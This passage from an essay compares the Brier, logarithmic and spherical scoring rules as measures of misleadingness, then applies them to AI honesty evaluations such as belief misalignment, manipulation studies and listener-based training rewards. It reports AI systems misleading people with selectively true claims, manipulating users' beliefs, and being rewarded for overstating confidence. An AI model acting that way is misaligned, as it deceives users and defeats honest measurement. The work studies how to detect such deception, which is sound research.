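Under the Brier and spherical rules, whether the message misled her depends on whether the analyst treats the weather as two questions or one. Even the sum of separate Brier scores depends on which questions the analyst asks. After the message, the sum is 0.484 if the analyst asks about each city, but 0.471 if the analyst first asks whether the two cities have the same weather, tells her the answer, and then asks about New York.

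With the Brier rule, an unrelated mistake can also turn a helpful message into a misleading one. Suppose a message raises a listener's credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.6, and it rains. She also has a credence of only 0.05 in the actual winner of a football match, which the message doesn't mention. Scored over the four combinations of weather and winner, her Brier score worsens from 1.403 to 1.411. The message made her belief about the rain more accurate, but it also concentrated more of her credence on the combination of rain and the wrong winner.

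The spherical rule avoids this second problem. When questions are independent, one minus the joint spherical score equals the product of one minus the score on each question. So adding an unrelated question on which the listener's credences don't change can shrink a message's misleadingness but can't reverse its sign.

Additivity also reduces the number of credences needed to score a set of predictions. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible sets of results. McCutcheon points out that to score someone's predictions by the logarithmic rule, we only need her credence in each match given the results so far. The Brier score for the whole tournament requires a credence in every possible set of results. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when calculating a total score for a long article with many claims, and additivity is a good reason to use the logarithmic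 rule there.

### Avoiding dilemmas about accuracy

Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I*, argue that only the Brier rule, up to a constant multiple, avoids a certain kind of dilemma. They treat a single credence as a point on a line, and a list of credences as a point in a space with one dimension for each option. They assume that the inaccuracy of a single credence is an increasing function f of its distance from its truth value (1 or 0), with f(0) = 0. They also assume that the inaccuracy of a list is the same function f of its straight-line distance from the list of truth values.

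We can now calculate the inaccuracy of a list by applying f to the straight-line distance, or by applying f to each credence and adding the results. If the two methods disagree, a person trying to be accurate gets conflicting advice and has no principled way to choose. Leitgeb and Pettigrew compare her to a panel of judges who may convict only if two claims are both true. A majority can accept each claim even though a majority thinks they aren't both true.

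Plain distance, f(x) = x, leads to such a conflict. In the move from (0.3, 0.35, 0.35) to (0.3, 0.7, 0), the separate distances add up to 1.4 both before and after, so the message is neutral. But the straight-line distance grows from 0.857 to 0.990, so the message is misleading. Squaring removes the conflict, because by Pythagoras's theorem the squared straight-line distance is the sum of the squared separate distances. No other function will do. If two credences are at distances a and c from their targets, agreement requires

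f(√(a² + c²)) = f(a) + f(c)

Let g(x²) = f(x). The condition becomes g(a² + c²) = g(a²) + g(c²), and the only increasing functions that satisfy it are g(t) = kt with k > 0. So f(x) = kx².

Leitgeb and Pettigrew give two variants. One scores a single option separately and the rest together. The other, which they think is the strongest, compares how urgently a person should change a credence under each method, measuring urgency by the slope of her expected inaccuracy.

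The logarithmic rule already fails the assumptions behind Leitgeb and Pettigrew's dilemmas. When the first option is true, it gives the same score to (0.3, 0.35, 0.35) and (0.3, 0.7, 0), which lie at different distances from the truth. Leitgeb and Pettigrew say that their result holds only within the Euclidean framework, which they assume without much defence. They also say that one could escape the dilemmas by arguing that the whole list of probabilities takes priority over its parts. A person judging messages can argue this, because she needs only one verdict on the change in the listener's beliefs and doesn't need a separate distance for each option that must agree with it.

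Levinstein, in *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, objects that using squared distance leads to absurd advice about changing one's mind. Alice is 95% sure that the car behind a door is blue rather than red. She also has a credence of 0.0005 that ghosts exist, which she considers unrelated to the car's color. The door opens, and in fairly good light she becomes 99% sure that the car is red. On Leitgeb and Pettigrew's account, she should adopt whichever credences fit this experience and have the highest expected accuracy, calculated from her old credences.

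Under the Brier rule, that means adding the same amount, about 0.47, to "red and ghosts" and to "red and no ghosts". The first rises from 0.000025 to 0.47, so Alice comes to think that ghosts are almost as likely as not. The logarithmic rule multiplies both credences by the same factor, which is the standard method, called Jeffrey conditionalization, and leaves her credence in ghosts at 0.0005. Leitgeb and Pettigrew had themselves found that the Brier rule conflicts with this method, in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2010), but they gave up the method rather than the rule. In a later post, *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020), Pettigrew concedes that on their approach the Brier rule doesn't even give the standard way of updating on evidence that is certain.

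Levinstein's case also counts against the Brier rule as a measure of misleadingness, even for an onlooker with no view about how people should revise their credences. Suppose the evidence supports Alice's original credences. Jeff is wrongly 99% sure that the car is red, and has a credence of 0.0005 in ghosts. A message moves him to the credences that the Brier rule recommended to Alice. His credence in a red car stays the same, but his credence in ghosts rises to 0.47. His Brier divergence from the evidence falls from 1.77 to 1.33, so the message counts as very helpful. Under the spherical rule, the message is misleading by 0.009. Under the logarithmic rule, it is infinitely misleading, because it removes all his credence from the slight possibility that the car is blue and there are ghosts.

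A defender of the Brier rule can score the car's colour and the existence of ghosts as separate questions, which makes the message misleading by 0.22. But then whether the message counts as misleading again depends on how the analyst divides the subject into questions.

### Symmetry between two sets of credences

Selten derives the Brier rule from four axioms. The first two are that the score doesn't change when the options are reordered or when an option with zero credence is added. The third is that the rule is strictly proper. The fourth, which Selten calls neutrality, is that the expected loss from holding credences p when q is right equals the expected loss from holding q when p is right, or D(q, p) = D(p, q) in divergence notation. The logarithmic and spherical rules satisfy the first three axioms, so only neutrality excludes them.

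Selten argues that if one of two theories is right and we don't know which, a fair measure of the distance between them should be symmetric, so that it favours neither. With messages, however, the two sides have different roles, because one is the truth, or what the evidence supports, and the other is somebody's belief. Suppose one listener has a credence of 0.5 when the evidence supports 1, and another has a credence of 1 when the evidence supports 0.5. A symmetric measure treats these errors as equally bad. But the second error seems worse, because that listener would bet everything he owns on an even chance, while the first listener is only too cautious.

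The Brier divergence is 0.25 for both listeners. The logarithmic divergence is 0.693 for the undecided listener and infinite for the certain one. The spherical divergence is slightly larger for the undecided listener, at 0.293 against 0.207. Both listeners choose wrongly in decisions with thresholds between 0.5 and 1, but the undecided listener loses most at thresholds near 0.5 and the certain listener at thresholds near 1. Their total losses can be equal for every such pair of credences only if every threshold has the same weight. So for yes/no questions, Selten's symmetry amounts to assuming that all decisions matter equally. A person judging messages may sometimes want to assume this but has no general reason to.

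McCutcheon adds an example without extreme credences. One listener gives 1/2 to an event whose true probability is 1/4. Another gives 1/4 to an independent event whose true probability is 1/2. By symmetry, they are equally far off. If each also has the correct credence in the other's event, and we score all four combinations of outcomes together, their Brier divergences are 0.063 and 0.078, although each has only added a correct belief. Under the logarithmic rule, adding a correct credence about an independent event never changes the loss.

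### What ratios do for the spherical rule

These arguments include no comparable proof for the spherical rule, but its dependence on ratios gives it some support. If a listener can say only that Dick and Harry are each three times as likely as Tom to be guilty, we can still calculate her score. We put (1, 3, 3) into the formula and get 0.771, without first making the numbers sum to 1.

This is only a small convenience, and the logarithmic score depends on the same ratios. When the credences sum to 1,

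−ln p = ln(1 + q₁/p + q₂/p + …)

The spherical score uses the squares of these ratios, which is why it also depends on how credence is spread over the falsehoods.

The spherical rule suits someone who thinks that ruling out a falsehood should always help, that the spread over falsehoods matters, and that penalties should have a limit. But other members of the pseudospherical family it belongs to, which Du describes, meet the same demands using a power other than the square. They also share some of its oddities, such as treating a move from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) as neutral.

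### Accepting more than one measure

Joyce doesn't try to choose a single rule, and doesn't need to, because he wants to show that credences should obey the laws of probability on every reasonable measure. He treats scoring rules as tools that third parties use to assess beliefs, not as incentives for the believer. An onlooker judging a message uses them in the same way. Joyce sets out properties that a measure might have, such as assessing each credence separately or treating truths and falsehoods alike, and leaves readers to decide which they accept. The Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules are all on his list of strictly proper measures.

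Someone who judges messages can't always leave the choice of rule open. A pluralist could call a message misleading if every acceptable rule counts it as misleading, helpful if every acceptable rule counts it as helpful, and unsettled otherwise. That works well for yes/no questions with known answers, where the rules agree. But if the Brier rule is acceptable, it would be unsettled whether Michelson and Morley misled the physicists of 1887. Most people would take that as a reason to reject the Brier rule, at least for such cases.

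Douven also denies that one rule suits every purpose, because some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. If a student gets a C, a teacher who expected a B was closer than one who expected an A. Douven considers rules that weight the squared error for each grade by that grade's distance from the true one, and proves that none of them is proper. Under one such rule, a teacher with credences of (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) in A, B and C expects a penalty of 0.123 for those credences but only 0.118 for (0.146, 0.548, 0.306). Douven thinks that whether this matters depends on why we are scoring. It matters for messages, because a speaker who talked the teacher into the second set of credences without any evidence would count as having helped.

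### Premises made for other purposes

In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, the philosopher John Norton argues that arguments of this kind assume what they set out to prove. He disputes the claim that accuracy alone requires credences to obey the laws of probability. The usual proof shows that, for any credences that break those laws, some credences that obey them have a better Brier score whatever turns out to be true. Norton points out that the proof fails if the exponent in the Brier rule is changed from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99. He concludes that the result comes from the choice of rule rather than from the idea of accuracy.

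His charge matters less for a measure of misleadingness, which assumes that the listener's credences sum to 1. Such a measure also doesn't depend on an exact theorem. With an exponent of 2.01, a person whose evidence supports 0.7 gets the best expected score at about 0.698, so few verdicts on real messages would change. But the uniqueness proofs are open to a similar complaint. McCutcheon accepts Selten's first three axioms and says that, for him, the fourth is therefore equivalent to the Brier rule. Locality is related to the logarithmic rule in the same way, so neither the fourth axiom nor locality can persuade anyone who doesn't already have a reason to want it.

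Strict propriety began as a way to get forecasters to report honestly. Norton recounts how weather forecasters once adjusted their reports to suit the scoring system. They did best to report the most probable temperature if the system counted exact hits, and the median temperature if it averaged the size of their errors. Nobody pays listeners for their credences, but a person judging messages still needs strict propriety, because without it a message that overclaims could count as helpful.

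Some other premises don't carry over. Leitgeb and Pettigrew wanted to prove that credences should sum to 1, so they needed a measure that also works for credences that don't. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that people with this aim reject rules that score only credences in complete possibilities, because those scores stay the same even when someone's other credences don't fit with them. An onlooker who assumes that the listener's credences are consistent doesn't have this reason to reject such rules. The demand for finite scores partly reflects the needs of examiners. Shuford and colleagues, who proved the locality theorem, worried that a teacher couldn't give a student a mark of minus infinity.

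Additivity matters more for judging messages than for scoring a single forecast, because an article or a conversation covers many questions and there is seldom one right way to divide them up. People can reasonably disagree about locality, which together with strict propriety leads to the logarithmic rule. Someone who only wants to know how far a message set a listener back in finding the truth can accept locality. Anyone who also wants to know whether the message left the listener confident of a particular falsehood has to reject it, and must then choose among many rules with no proof that one of them is right.

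## What the choice does to measures of AI honesty

An AI system can mislead people without stating anything false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a model that was restricted to accurate claims but still raised people's belief in conspiracy theories somewhat, apparently by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Checking each sentence for truth would miss this, so some researchers measure how a system's messages change a listener's beliefs. This requires a rule for turning beliefs into a number. Most use plain distance from the truth, the raw size of the change, or a cut-off, and few give a reason for their choice.

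### Belief misalignment

The AI measure closest to misleadingness is belief misalignment, which Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. Two language models hold a conversation about a short list of facts, each of which is true (1) or false (0). One model plays a speaker who knows the facts, and the other plays the listener. A further model estimates the listener's belief in each fact as the conversation goes on. The measure is then

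belief misalignment = (total error after − total error before) / number of the speaker's messages

where total error is the sum, over all the facts, of the plain distance between belief and truth.

In one example, a buyer starts out believing that a house has all five features on a list, and she is wrong about two of them. The seller answers honestly. Her errors stay at 2 after the first update, then fall to 1 and then 0. That is a drop of 2 over three updates, so belief misalignment is −2/3. An earlier metric, deceptive regret, averages how far beliefs move per message, in any direction. This honest seller gets a high score of 2 because the buyer changed a belief six times over the three updates. Skyrms's quantity of information differs from misleadingness in the same way, since it also measures how far beliefs move regardless of whether they move toward the truth.

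The speakers had four tasks: getting a buyer to view a house, advising a patient on how to have more energy, asking for a donation to charity, and bargaining over books, hats and balls. Twenty annotators rated 60 of the dialogues, 15 per task, from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with their ratings (0.788), followed by deceptive regret (0.738). Three metrics that score each of the speaker's statements separately had correlations between 0.58 and 0.67.

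The speakers were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral Instruct and four versions of Llama 3.1. All date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

Abdulhai and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, to lower its belief misalignment in the house task. It reached 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. The base model, arguably the fairer comparison, scored 0.42. Training also lowered the score for succeeding at the task from 0.52 to 0.40.

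These figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, which hides whether the listener's beliefs became more or less accurate. Raw scores in the house task mostly lie between −1 and 0.5. If the rescaling maps that range linearly onto 0 to 1, a speaker who left the buyer as accurate as before would score 0.67. A score of 0.49 would mean that the buyer ended up better informed, and training would have made an already helpful speaker more helpful.

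Some other results are also hard to interpret as measures of honesty. In the house task, the largest instruction-tuned Llama model scored as more misleading when told to be honest (0.75) than when told to lie (0.47), and it scored 0.68 with no special instructions. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model resist the instruction to lie, and that a model trying to be honest may add so many caveats that it confuses the listener. The metric may also partly reflect something else, such as how the listener reacts to different styles of speech.

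### What absolute error rewards

Absolute error, or plain distance, isn't a proper score. This matters less when the speaker knows all the facts, as in these four tasks, but AI advisers are often uncertain. As the rain example showed, moving a listener from a well-supported 0.7 to certainty counts as help under absolute error, although it worsens her expected Brier score. Training an adviser to minimise absolute error would therefore teach it to overstate its confidence whenever it thought something more likely than not.

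Absolute error can also give the wrong verdict when the facts are certain. Suppose two facts are both true, the listener has a credence of 0.5 in each, and a message moves her to 0.95 in one and 0.10 in the other:

| Rule | Before | After | Misleadingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 1.000 | 0.950 | −0.050 |
| Brier | 0.500 | 0.813 | +0.313 |
| Logarithmic | 1.386 | 2.354 | +0.968 |
| Spherical | 0.586 | 0.891 | +0.305 |

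Absolute error weighs every change in probability equally, so moving the listener from 50% to 95% confidence in a truth (a gain of 0.45) outweighs moving her from 50% to 90% confidence in a falsehood (a loss of 0.40). Under the three proper rules, the loss is larger than the gain.

The flaw is harmless when a message concerns one fact and the evaluator knows the answer for certain. Every proper rule then agrees with absolute error about whether the message misled, though not about how much. The same is true for several facts, as long as the message doesn't move some of the listener's beliefs towards the truth and others away from it.

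Absolute error is also harmless if the listener's beliefs are always 0 or 1 and the facts are known. Every error is then 0 or 1, and squaring it changes nothing, so absolute error equals the Brier score. This may well describe the results above, since the model that estimates the listener's beliefs has to answer with a whole number, and the published examples contain only zeros and ones.

But whole-number estimates lose most of the information a scoring rule is meant to measure. If the estimate is 1 whenever the listener's credence is above 0.5, the score is the loss from a single decision with a threshold of 0.5, so it is proper but not strictly proper. A message that raises her credence from 0.7 to 1 doesn't change the score, while one that raises it from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a complete change of mind.

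### What human ratings can show

The main evidence for belief misalignment as a metric is its correlation with human ratings. This evidence supports measuring effects on the listener, since both metrics that measured them correlated better with the ratings than the three that judged statements separately. It's weaker evidence for choosing between those two. If we treat the 60 dialogues as a random sample, a correlation of 0.788 is compatible with a true value from about 0.67 to 0.87.

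The ratings also can't show that absolute error is better than a proper rule, because none of the five metrics was a proper rule. Adding one might not have helped, because when beliefs are all 0 or 1, the absolute, Brier and spherical errors each equal the number of facts the listener has wrong. All three would therefore correlate equally with any set of ratings. The logarithmic score would be infinite whenever the listener had even one fact wrong.

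A better study would use messages on which the rules disagree. Researchers could show people a listener's credences before and after a message and ask whether she is now better informed. Good test cases would include the alibi in the murder case and a message that moves her credences from (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) to (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) when the first option is true, which is misleading only under the Brier rule. The answers would bear on whether it matters how credence is spread over falsehoods, which philosophers have argued about mostly from their own intuitions.

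Ratings can't be used to decide whether a rule should be proper. Suppose an adviser whose evidence supports a probability of 0.7 makes a hundred listeners certain. Seventy of them turn out to be right, and raters who know the outcomes may see nothing wrong in those cases. Absolute error could match these ratings better than the Brier rule, but it would still reward the adviser for overclaiming. People who rate how "deceptive" a message is may also be judging what the speaker intended as well as what the listener came to believe.

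### Recent evaluations that track beliefs

In studies with human listeners, people usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and researchers report the change. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found an average change of about 16 points in a study of 1,035 people talking to manipulative AI systems. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people's ratings moved 15.3 points towards the system's goal, but only 3.3 points when the interface flagged manipulative tactics during the conversation.

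Neither study scores beliefs against the truth. *The Hidden Puppet Master* has a good reason not to, because scoring rules require a settled answer and people can reasonably interpret some of its statements differently, such as "AI can provide emotional support".

If the system is promoting a clear falsehood, however, movement towards its goal is the same thing as the rise in absolute error. This treats every 15-point change alike, while proper rules treat them very differently:

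| Credence in the falsehood | Absolute error | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.038 | 0.17 | 0.028 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.173 | 0.36 | 0.233 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.263 | 1.39 | 0.190 |

Two systems could therefore have the same average shift even if one mostly raises mild doubts in well-informed people and the other mostly makes believers nearly certain.

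*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses cut-offs. Among people who start on the opposite side from the system's goal, it counts how many cross the midpoint of 50, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as changing sides but a move from 10 to 49 does not. Among everyone else, it counts how many become more convinced. The results are odds ratios relative to people who read flip cards instead of talking to an AI. This comparison is closer to Sobel's definition of deception than to misleadingness, because it compares the message with another one the listener could have received.

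Other researchers use AI listeners, which makes it easy to ask about beliefs after every message. In the party game Werewolf, some players are secretly wolves, and the others, the villagers, try to find them. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how 40 models' suspicions changed after 1,224 messages in which one player accused another or voiced suspicion of them. The models reported their beliefs on a scale from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). A direct accusation raised suspicion of the accused by an average of 0.98 if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if the accuser was a wolf.

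These averages show that the models are credulous, but not how often they were misled, because a wolf's accusation can be true. Scoring the beliefs against the players' real roles would measure that, but it requires converting the scale to probabilities. If +3 means a probability of 0.95, a model that gives +3 to a villager has a logarithmic penalty of 3.0. If +3 means 0.999, the penalty is 6.9.

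*WOLF* (2025), another evaluation based on the same game, does use a proper rule. It applies the Brier rule to players' suspicions that a statement is deceptive, and argues that suspicion is only useful if a value of 0.6 means deception about 60% of the time. This is a reason to use any strictly proper rule, not the Brier rule in particular. The Brier score also depends on how well the suspicions separate lies from honest statements, so it isn't purely a measure of calibration.

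In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arrange truthful social media posts to suggest a rumour that the posts don't establish. They count how often a model accepts the rumour, and how often it does so after reporting at least 0.8 confidence in its own reading of the posts. They judge the model's answers by what the evidence supports rather than by what is true, which is the right standard for assessing how a reader handles evidence. But a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a model that finds the rumour slightly more likely than not from one that is certain of it.

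*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) finds that advice from a single AI consultant tends to make people more confident even when they remain wrong. It reports people's accuracy and confidence separately, whereas a proper score would combine them.

Another approach is to score the text instead of readers' beliefs. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gives a model three favourable and three unfavourable facts about something like a financial product. The model writes one neutral summary and another for an institution that wants people to sign up. The paper compares the two summaries on which facts appear, how much space each gets, their order, how many figures are kept and how the wording frames them. Across 12 models, the choice of facts hardly differed between the summaries, but the framing was clearly more favourable in the one written for the institution.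 This approach needs no scoring rule, but it does need a way to weigh the five kinds of distortion against each other, and it can't show whether the slanted summary made any reader's beliefs less accurate.

### Rewarding a writer for its readers' forecasts

If a measure of listeners' accuracy becomes a training target, a model will learn to exploit its flaws. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) used a proper scoring rule to train the 2023 model Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that help a reader forecast the answer to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the right answer. They explain why the rule should be strictly proper, but they "simply choose" the logarithmic rule among those that are.

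The reward doesn't subtract the score the reader had before reading the paragraph. This makes no difference to training, because that score is the same whichever paragraph the model writes. But anyone who wants to know whether the paragraphs mislead people would have to subtract it.

During training, another model stands in for the reader. It lists the possible answers and gives each a probability, but these may not sum to 1. Park's objection to scoring only the truth then applies, because giving every answer a high probability would earn a high reward. Band and colleagues solve this by subtracting more than 1 point for each unit by which the total differs from 1. For example, a reader whose probabilities sum to 1.1 can gain at most ln 1.1, or about 0.095, and loses more than 0.1.

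The evaluation of the trained model switches from the logarithmic rule to calibration error because some readers give the right answer zero credence, which makes the logarithmic score infinite. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident readers are and how often they are right. On this measure, the model did much better than models trained only for factual accuracy, including with human readers.

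But calibration error is a poor measure of misleadingness. Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.9 in "yes" on half of a set of questions and 0.1 on the other half, and "yes" is right at those rates. A message persuades her that she can't tell the questions apart, so she moves to 0.5 on all of them. Her calibration error is zero before and after, but her Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25. Band and colleagues are aware of this weakness and also plot the full range of confidences.

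The Brier rule would have avoided the infinite scores in both training and evaluation. But the logarithmic rule is easier to apply to open-ended questions, because it requires only the reader's credence in the right answer, while the Brier rule also requires her credence in every wrong answer she considers.

*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) uses an improper reward. A model explains which of two images people would prefer, and a second model reads the explanation and gives a probability for each image. Part of the first model's reward is the amount by which the second model's probability for the right image exceeds 0.5, or zero if it doesn't. If the evidence supports 0.7 for one image, an explanation that leaves the second model at 0.7 for that image earns an average of 0.14 from this part, and one that makes it certain of that image earns an average of 0.35.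 If an explanation moves the second model from 0.5 to near-certainty of the wrong image, this part of the reward stays at zero. The stated aim is to produce explanations that convince an independent judge, and the reward suits that aim better than it suits informing the judge.

Some rewards don't use probabilities. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), the speaker's reward increases with how closely the words of the listener's answer match the correct answer, so the speaker gets the same reward for a listener's lucky guess as for a well-founded belief.

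*SanSi* (2026) describes a simple repair for a related problem, in which a model learns to state its own probabilities. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to the answer it picked. If an answer is right 70% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, picking it earns −0.2 on average, so training lowers that probability. At 0.7, the average reward is zero and training stops lowering it. These training steps follow the Brier score.

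### Training under five proper rules

All strictly proper rules reward the same forecasts in theory, so one might expect them to produce the same model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this with one model, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained it on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events with each of five rules and tested it on 965 others. Two of the rules came from the beta family, one with most of its weight on low thresholds (α = 2, β = 8) and one with most of its weight near 0.5 (α = β = 8). Lower scores are better here:

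| Trained with | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.1823 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.1835 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.1856 |
| Beta (2, 8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.1859 |
| Beta (8, 8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.1902 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.2097 |

Of the five models, only the Brier-trained and log-trained ones scored best on the rule they were trained with, by just 0.0005 and 0.0053 respectively. The Brier-trained model had a better spherical score than the model trained with the spherical rule.

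These rankings are fragile. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for each of the two leading rules, the log-trained models scored better on average under both rules. When they instead took the median of five forecasts per question from the original models, the Brier-trained model beat the log-trained one under both. The kinds of error differed more consistently. The Brier-trained models' forecasts carried more information about outcomes, while the log-trained models' forecasts had less bias and less random variation.

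Turtel and colleagues limited all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring them, so the log-trained models never received the full logarithmic penalty. The experiment also covers only one model and one set of questions, so it doesn't show that the choice of proper rule matters little in general.

Turtel and colleagues score the model's own forecasts, not the beliefs people form from its messages. A user's belief matches the forecast only if the user sees the number and adopts it. A model can privately forecast a 0.3 probability for an event and still write that it "may well happen", leading the reader to believe the probability is 0.6. A model with a good forecasting score can therefore still mislead, though one that forecasts badly is unlikely to inform its readers well.

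### Squared error as a penalty for deception

Economists also use scoring rules to describe what deception costs the speaker. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, consider a speaker who reports on some quantity, such as the value of a firm, and wants the listener's estimate to be high. She pays a cost for lying, which depends on how far her report departs from the literally true one. She also pays a cost for deception:

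deception cost = (e/2) × (listener's estimate − speaker's estimate)²

Here e is the weight on deception. The squared gap is the divergence that corresponds to squared error, with the speaker's own expectation as the benchmark. The measure doesn't subtract the listener's starting error, so it penalizes the speaker for leaving a mistake uncorrected as well as for causing one.

The penalty depends only on the two estimates, not on how certain the listener is, but in this model the logarithmic rule would rank the possible reports in the same order. Bertomeu and Cheynel assume that the quantity and all the noise are normally distributed, and that reports and estimates are linear in their inputs. The listener is therefore equally uncertain after every report, and forward KL is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the squared gap between the two estimates.

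They also assume that the listener knows the speaker's strategy and corrects for it. Even literally true reports are imperfect in their model because the available language adds noise. Suppose the speaker knows the quantity exactly, this noise has the same variance as the quantity, and the weight on lying is 1. A report then removes 50% of the listener's uncertainty (measured by variance) when e is 0 and 95% when e is 4. The average exaggeration also rises, from 0.50 to 0.81 standard deviations of the quantity. Reports become more informative even as they become less literally true, because the listener expects the exaggeration and subtracts it.

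The users of an AI system may not know how much it exaggerates. Abdulhai and colleagues assume a listener who takes each stated fact to be true with high probability, which is nearly the opposite of a rational listener. The same exaggeration would mislead their listener without harming the rational one under any of the usual rules, so an evaluator's choice of listener can matter more than the choice of rule.

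### What an evaluator should report

Evaluators can help readers most by publishing the listener's credences before and after each message, together with the right answers, so that anyone who prefers another rule can recompute the results. The credences should be unrounded probabilities rather than whole numbers or verdicts, because information lost in rounding can't be recovered.

The evaluator should also name the rule and say why it suits the purpose. If the only reason is that the rule is strictly proper, it makes sense to report both the Brier and logarithmic results and say how many messages have a different sign under the two rules. For yes/no questions, a Murphy diagram shows which decisions account for the difference. The Brier and spherical verdicts can also depend on whether the evaluator scores each fact separately or whole combinations of facts.

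If a report uses KL divergence with a reference forecast as the benchmark, it should print the formula with the benchmark as the first argument. The phrase "the KL divergence between the two" doesn't specify the order of the arguments, which can change whether a message counts as misleading.

Evaluators need to take special care with floors when the listeners are AIs, which often state probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a listener starts at 0.5 on each of 100 yes/no questions, and a system's messages make it certain of the right answer to 96 and the wrong answer to 4. If the evaluator limits credences to between 0.001 and 0.999, the average logarithmic misleadingness is −0.42. With limits one millionth away from 0 and 1, it is −0.14, and with limits one billionth away, it is +0.14. The system is therefore classed as helpful or misleading depending on a setting that many evaluators would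 leave in the code without reporting it. An evaluator should state the limits and the share of credences they affect, and could add the Brier result, which is −0.21 and needs no limits.

How an evaluator averages scores across dialogues can also change whether a speaker counts as misleading. Belief misalignment divides each dialogue's change in error by the number of messages in it. If a two-message dialogue raises the listener's error by 1 and a ten-message dialogue lowers it by 2, their scores are 0.5 and −0.2. The average is +0.15, so the speaker appears to mislead, even though total error fell by 1 over the two dialogues. Dividing by the number of messages makes sense if the evaluator wants to know how misleading a typical message is, but then longer dialogues should count for more in the average.

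Averaging listeners' beliefs before scoring is even riskier. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 and a message moves two listeners from 0.5, one to 0.8 and the other to 0.2, their average belief stays the same and the message looks harmless. But both listeners have a worse expected score under every strictly proper rule when they are scored separately.
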